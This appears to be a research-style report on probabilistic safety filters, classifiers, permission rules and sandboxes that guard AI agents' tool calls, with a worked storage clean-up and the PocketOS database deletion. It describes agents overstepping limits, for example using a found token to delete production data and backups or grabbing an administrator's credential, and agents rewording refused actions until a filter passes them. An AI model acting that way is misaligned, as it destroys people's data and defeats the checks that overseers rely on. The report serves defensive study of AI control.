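### Allowing for a range of distributions

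A distributionally robust constraint applies the risk limit to every distribution in a chosen set, instead of to a single estimate:

Pr_P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ for every distribution P in the set

The Cantelli margin described earlier is an example that protects against all distributions with a given mean and variance. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour protect against a much smaller set, the Gaussian distributions whose mean and covariance are within the likely estimation error. In simulations with a 5 percent risk limit and 1,259 samples, their planner's actual risk was 1 to 2 percent, compared with about 4.8 percent for a planner that knew the true values, but its route was slightly worse. Their guarantee still requires Gaussian noise and independent samples.

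Designers can avoid assuming a shape by including every distribution within a certain total variation distance, d, of the estimate. This means that no event's probability differs from the estimate by more than d, so

real risk ≤ estimated risk + d

If the limit is 0.1 percent and the estimate is 0.05 percent, the filter can approve the action only if d, the estimate's possible error, is at most 0.05 percentage points. If d were 1 percentage point, the filter would refuse every action. Confirming that the estimate is accurate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about as much data as measuring the rare event directly.

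### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. It turns a forecaster's record into a margin:

1. Collect K past cases and measure how far off the forecast was in each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at position (K + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, as the margin for the next forecast.

The next error will be within this margin with probability at least 1 − γ, however poor the forecaster is. With 99 past cases and γ = 0.05, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The margin is infinite if there are fewer than 999 cases for γ = 0.001, or fewer than 99,999 for γ = 0.00001.

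The guarantee requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Vogel and colleagues' pendulum met this condition because the controller did not affect the disturbances. A filter on an AI agent, however, changes the data it is meant to predict. Suppose an operator calibrates the filter on unfiltered runs, in which agents usually edit a database directly. Once the filter starts blocking those edits, the agents write scripts instead, and the calibration runs contain few scripts.

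*Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for a car among pedestrians who react to it. The margin affects the car's plan, the plan changes what the pedestrians do, and their new behaviour may invalidate the margin. The method divides the possible situations into regions and assumes that the distribution of errors varies by at most d within each. It then chooses a margin that covers a fraction 1 − γ + d of past errors instead of 1 − γ. With γ = 5 percent and d = 2 percent, the margin must cover 97 percent of past errors instead of 95 percent.

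In simulated traffic, the car succeeded in more than 99.5 percent of runs. But the repair works only if the change in behaviour, d, is smaller than the limit, γ, so a limit of 0.1 percent would allow almost no change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian can switch abruptly from yielding to crossing. An AI agent can change its behaviour just as abruptly when a filter rejects its first plan.

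### Asking several forecasters

One can run several forecasters as an ensemble and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Frauenknecht and colleagues do this with neural networks in their filter, assuming that the networks are accurate where they agree.

Language models can agree on a prediction that is wrong. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models from different companies to predict, before the work started, whether it would succeed. The models agreed in 87 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were correct. When the experimenters asked them to look for bugs in the finished code, the models agreed less often, in 44 percent of cases, but 38 percent of the shared predictions were correct.

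In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models agreed on the most likely result in 92 percent of matches. This is weaker evidence of shared errors, because many matches have a clear favourite.

Shared errors remove most of the benefit of extra checks. If three forecasters each miss 5 percent of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, only 1 in 8,000 dangerous actions gets past all three. If they share a blind spot that covers 4 percent of dangerous actions, at least 1 in 25 gets past all three.

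### The worst plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a bound on risk that accounts for not knowing which theory of the world is right. A Bayesian forecaster gives each theory a prior weight and updates it as data arrives. The usual forecast averages the theories' predictions, whereas the proposed bound uses the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible.

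Suppose an agent wants to empty a folder, and the filter is considering three theories:

| Theory | Weight after seeing the data | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The folder holds only test files | 90% | 0.1% |
| Some links lead to live files | 8% | 5% |
| The folder itself is live | 2% | 60% |

The average risk is 1.7 percent. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. At α = 0.1, only the first theory qualifies and the bound is 0.1 percent, which is lower than the average. At α = 0.05, the second also qualifies and the bound is 5 percent. At α = 0.01, all three qualify and the bound is 60 percent.

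The theorem says how small α must be. If

α < β × (prior weight of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − β, the bound is at least as high as the real risk at every step and for every action. Unlike conformal prediction, this doesn't need exchangeable data. But the true theory has to be on the list, and nobody knows its prior weight. If that weight is one in a million and β is 5 percent, α must be below 1 in 20 million. The filter would then have to consider very unlikely theories, and one of them will often predict harm.

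The experiment shows the same trade-off. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. With α near 0, the filter rejected almost everything. With α near 1, it rejected little and explosions were frequent, and the filter usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it performed much like a filter that used the average.

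The data may also record harm incorrectly. As long as the records are accurate, the theories "harm occurred" and "the log shows harm" fit them equally well. With a small enough α, both remain on the list. If the true theory counts tampering with the log as harmful, the filter can then avoid even the first instance of tampering. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to do these calculations for realistic theories, and how to keep an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

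Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a forecaster that hides danger in pursuit of a goal of its own. One assumption is that training never rewards the forecaster for the effects of its predictions. The guarantee is relative to what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from the data, and that conclusion may be wrong. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

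*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that stops following its reward-seeking policy when "unknown unknowns" carry enough weight. No program can decide exactly when that condition holds, so a real system would need an approximation.

### Blind spots shared with the agent

A forecaster's average error rate can be misleading if the forecaster makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose it misses 1 percent of dangerous commands in tests. In use, the agent proposes dangerous commands mainly when it has misunderstood something. If the forecaster makes the same mistake in 60 percent of those cases, it misses about 60 percent of the dangerous commands proposed in use.

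Using a different model may not be enough. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT was 23 percentage points more confident about its own code than about another company's, but Gemini was 19 points more confident about GPT's code than about its own. Confidence was too high in every combination of models. Operators should therefore measure the filter's miss rate on dangerous actions that their own agent has proposed in tests. A general collection of dangerous commands would make the filter look better than it is.

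### Inputs chosen by an attacker

A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs averages over situations that arise by chance, but an attacker who plants instructions in an email or a web page chooses the situation. Even if a filter misjudges only 1 text in 100,000, the attacker needs to find just one such text and may then be able to use it repeatedly. No number of failure-free trials on ordinary text therefore puts a limit on this risk.

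The forecaster may also read the planted text and be misled along with the agent. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) cites early evidence that agents often trust the output of their tools blindly. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves hostile inputs to future work. Until someone solves this, operators are safer setting the agent's permissions as if outside text could make it do anything those permissions allow.

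### Refused actions that come back

When a filter refuses an action, the agent usually revises it and tries again. If the filter wrongly approves a fraction q of harmful proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of m attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − q)^m

| Harmful proposals wrongly approved | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
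| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

Real attempts aren't independent. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same command, repeating the command doesn't change the result. But the chance could be higher than in the table if the agent learns from each refusal which wording or route the filter accepts.

Angell and colleagues observed a similar effect in language models' own refusals. One model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

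To keep the chance of a wrong approval below 5 percent over ten attempts, the filter could wrongly approve only about 0.5 percent of harmful proposals at each attempt. An operator could also cap the number of attempts and then hand the decision to a person. But many revisions are improvements, such as an email without the confidential attachment. After a refusal, the filter should therefore require the new proposal to remove the predicted harm, and the refusal should stand if only the wording or the tool has changed.

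## How would the filter handle one real task, and what does it add to simpler guards?

In a routine clean-up of cloud storage, the filter would mainly limit the total risk from the few deletions that nobody can undo. Simpler guards can handle most of the other calls, and two fixed rules could sometimes make the same decisions as the filter. An access token with fewer permissions would probably have prevented an AI agent from deleting a company's production database in April 2026, without any forecast.

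### Clearing out cloud storage

The risk figures in this illustrative example are invented. A company asks an agent to clear unused data from its cloud storage and accepts a 1 percent chance that the task destroys something the company still needs. The agent plans 400 tool calls. In 340 of them it lists folders, reads access logs and checks what each archive contains. In another 55 it moves or deletes files that the operator can restore from a recent snapshot. The last five calls permanently delete old archives along with their snapshots, because the company pays for the space until both are gone.

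| How the 1% is divided | Limit per call | Clean trials needed to confirm the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 400 calls | 0.0025% | About 120,000 |
| Only among the five permanent deletions | 0.2% | About 1,500 |

The last column uses the 3/n rule. Concentrating the budget lets each permanent deletion carry 80 times as much risk.

It reduces testing only if the operator can test deletions separately. A set of 300 tasks contains 120,000 calls, of which 1,500 are permanent deletions, so an operator who has to run whole tasks needs 300 either way. The operator could test deletions separately by using archives from 1,500 past clean-ups, where the company already knows which data it later needed, and checking that every deletion the filter approves was harmless.

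Giving the other 395 calls no share of the budget assumes that the snapshots work and that nothing leaks out before a restore. Suppose 1 percent of the 55 reversible changes are mistakes and 1 percent of restores fail. The risk from those changes is then up to

55 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.55%

which is more than half the budget. Setting that much aside would leave 0.09 percent for each permanent deletion, and confirming this lower limit would take about 3,300 clean trials. Reading is harmless only if the agent can't send what it reads outside the company. Even a working snapshot may come too late if a billing program runs overnight, finds a folder missing and sends customers the wrong invoices. The operator should therefore test a restore before the task starts and check which programs use the data.

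### An approval, a refusal and an empty budget

The filter deducts the upper bound on each permanent deletion's risk from the budget when the deletion runs.

| Proposed permanent deletion | Upper bound on risk | Decision | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build logs from 2019 | 0.08% | Approve | 0.92% |
| A database volume labelled "staging" | 5% | Refuse | 0.92% |
| Three old project archives | 0.2% each | Approve | 0.32% |
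| An archive found during the task | 0.2% | Approve | 0.12% |
| Another archive found during the task | 0.2% | Refuse | 0.12% |

Before approving the first deletion, the filter lists the files, follows any links, and confirms that no program has opened the logs for 14 months and that no scheduled job refers to them. The bound of 0.08 percent comes from about 3,750 similar past deletions, none of which caused harm.

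The filter detects that a live service is using the database volume, even though the "staging" label suggests that the volume is only for testing. It blocks the deletion and adds the volume to a list for its owner, and the agent moves on to the next archive. This task has an unusually good fallback, since leaving data where it is costs only storage fees. If the agent next proposes a script that deletes the same volume, the filter blocks that too because the predicted harm is the same.

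The budget runs out because the agent finds two archives that were not in its plan. Deleting the second would bring the total risk to 1.08 percent, so the filter refuses, although it has already approved deleting four archives with the same individual risk. It shows a person the new total and asks them to decide. The person could accept 1.08 percent, but it would be better to find out who owns the archive, because that might bring the risk of deleting it below the remaining 0.12 percent.

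### Permission rules

Two fixed rules would have led to the same decisions. One would block the permanent deletion of any volume that a live service uses, and the other would allow at most five permanent deletions per task. If each deletion carries a risk of no more than 0.2 percent, the cap keeps the total risk within 1 percent without anyone having to track it. The filter allows more work when the risks differ. It could approve 12 deletions as safe as deleting the build logs, while the cap would stop the agent after five.

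*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies a trigger, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. With handwritten rules, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The rules also stopped more than 90 percent of unsafe code runs and added only milliseconds. However, the tests show little about how well the rules prevent deletions, because the agent itself refused all 30 requests to delete sensitive files, leaving the rules nothing to stop.

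Rules written by a language model caught 87 percent of the risky code. Some rules failed because the model had listed only the sensitive files that appeared in its examples and missed similar ones. Another rule was too strict and banned a robot from pouring any liquid, even to water a plant.

In *VerAct*, Nguyen reports a larger test in which a language model proposes actions and a symbolic program checks them against constraints such as medication limits and spending thresholds. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, the system succeeded 80.1 percent of the time and never violated a constraint. Guardrails based on generated code succeeded 15.4 percent of the time. Having language models verify their own actions made performance 41 percent worse, mainly because the models confused the timing of events or made arithmetic errors.

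If the episodes were independent, zero violations would put the violation rate below about 1 in 9,400. But a correct program can't approve an action that breaks a constraint it checks, so the result mainly confirms that the program works. In the storage task, someone would still have to think of the rule about volumes in use.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives rules from a hazard analysis used in aviation. Designers list the people the agent could affect, what each could lose and which actions would cause that loss. They then specify what the agent must never do, must do, may do freely and may do only with confirmation. In the paper's example, a calendar agent moves a meeting and accidentally tells colleagues about the user's medical appointment. For the storage task, the same analysis might produce a rule that the agent must restore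 another copy of the data before each permanent deletion.

Doshi and colleagues checked their calendar rules in a formal model. They searched every action sequence up to a fixed length and found leaks only when the rules were absent. They have not yet enforced the rules on a running agent. The approach also relies on labels that describe what each tool can do, so a deletion tool wrongly labelled as reversible could get past a correct rule.

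Rules protect more reliably when software enforces them than when they appear only in the agent's instructions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a rules file and with a gate that blocks destructive requests. With a neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one case, an agent tried to purge a calendar with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate blocked it seven times.

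Some rules in current products are too coarse for a storage clean-up. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), one Claude Code mode automatically approves the `rm` deletion command inside the working directory. If the company's cloud storage appeared as a folder there, that rule would presumably approve deletions in it too.

### A sandbox with snapshots

A guard with a sandbox can run a command and see what it does before deciding whether to keep the result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that does this for shell commands. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command and withholds the output. A language model then compares a short report of the effects with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. This helps with a command such as `make clean`, which may delete temporary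 build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file whose contents don't appear in the command.

Caper had the lowest rate of harm among the systems tested on two benchmarks. On 682 tasks that could lead to harm such as data loss or leaked passwords, 6.7 percent of its runs ended in harm, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 percent for six existing systems. On 102 tasks with harmful code hidden inside a tool, the rate was 7.8 percent, compared with at least 35.3 percent for the others. Caper blocked only 1 percent of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. Wu and colleagues built the second benchmark themselves, and it suits a system that observes what tools do.

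They also tried giving the language model predicted effects instead of observed ones. Predicted effects reduced harm but not false blocks, while observed effects reduced both. In Zhao and colleagues' test, by contrast, real outcomes from a sandbox did no better than forecasts. One likely reason for the difference is that the hidden code in the Caper test did its damage within a single command, whereas some violations in Zhao and colleagues' test came several steps later.

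Caper can restore only its own sandbox, which has no outside network access. The storage clean-up consists of requests to an outside provider, so the operator would have to rely on the provider's snapshots. The snapshots would protect the 55 reversible changes but not the five permanent deletions. A rehearsal on a copy of the storage would show which files disappear, but not which live services still need them.

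### A classifier for each action

Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model as a classifier to approve or block actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick first check that errs toward blocking and a slower second check that reconsiders whatever the first flags. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, because either could mislead it into approving a dangerous action.

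In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

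At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, the storage task would have one or two false blocks in 400 calls. Each would usually lead to one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software hands over to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. These limits also restrict how often an agent can retry a dangerous action.

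A classifier could keep the task within its risk budget. If 1 percent of the agent's proposed permanent deletions were mistakes and the classifier missed 17 percent of those, the risk would be 0.17 percent per deletion, or up to 0.85 percent for five. With a miss rate of 30 percent, the total could reach 1.5 percent. Auto mode doesn't keep a running total of risk, so it wouldn't detect the difference.

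The assumption that only 1 percent of proposals are mistakes may be too optimistic when the request is vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, some of which asked the agent to clean up old files. The correct answers often allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the requests didn't include this limit.

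| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | With the scope written down | Tasks that ended with out-of-scope changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% | 13 of 128 |
| Codex | 93% | 20–26% | 54 of 128 |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 24 of 128 |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, so the classifiers had almost no basis for flagging them. Stronger models did not consistently help. Adding a sentence about which files the agent was allowed to change reduced both missed violations and false blocks. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.8 percent per task.

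Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, so a real operator's instructions would probably be less complete. Still, replacing "clear unused data" with a list of permitted projects and owners takes much less work than building a forecaster. A filter would need the same list, because even a perfect forecast of what a deletion will remove doesn't show whether the user wanted it removed.

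The classifiers also lacked information about what they were approving. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only an identification number. When the scope was written down but the classifiers couldn't read earlier output, they missed 60 percent of out-of-scope cancellations. Access to that output reduced the share to 4 percent. Codex's classifier approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, often because they seemed reversible or limited in scale.

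### Asking a person

People rarely read approval prompts carefully enough to catch the mistakes that no rule covers. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

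Having both auto mode and a person check each command would have helped very little. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and people blocked only six of those, so together they would have blocked 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a company's engineers would. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

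If the storage agent asked for approval at every call, the five permanent deletions could come after 395 other prompts. Asking only about those five should get them more attention. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are shown, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, though it doesn't prove that they judge them better. The agent could therefore present all five deletions as one plan that lists each archive's owner, the date it was last used and any remaining copies.

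### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting provider, Railway.

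The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete volumes. A single request deleted the database and its attached backups in nine seconds. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

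A token that could only change domain settings would have made the request fail, whatever the agent had inferred. Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but its website didn't make the choice clear. Crane says the tokens had no such limits. PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive actions, but they didn't stop it.

A sandbox with no network connection would have stopped the request too, but an agent that manages hosted services needs some access to the provider. If the operator had approved Railway's address for work on staging, the deletion could have gone through the same address.

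A classifier like auto mode's would have had good reason to block the action, because the user hadn't asked for any deletion and the agent was using a credential it had found while looking for a way around an error. Anthropic lists similar behaviour among the things auto mode should block. Based on Anthropic's published tests, the classifier might have had an 80 to 90 percent chance of blocking the action. A person might have been less likely to block it, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers.

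A filter that relied on the agent's belief about staging would have forecast a harmless deletion and approved it. It could also have wrongly treated the deletion as reversible. Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions requested directly by software took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way 11 days earlier, and a Railway employee explained this limit on the 48-hour window in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*.

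Looking several steps ahead would not have helped here, because one call did all the damage. The filter needed to look up which service was using the volume. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single guard can check both what the user wants and whether the current environment is safe to act in, because the information becomes available at different stages. PocketOS's written rules covered what the user wanted, but nothing checked whether the environment was safe to act in.

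Railway has since made volumes deleted by software recoverable for 48 hours as well, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). During this period the volume is frozen, and administrators restore it through an emailed link, according to another support thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. A filter could therefore count such a deletion as reversible, but only if someone restores the volume within 48 hours, after which the data could be permanently lost. Any service that depends on the volume would be down until someone opened that email.
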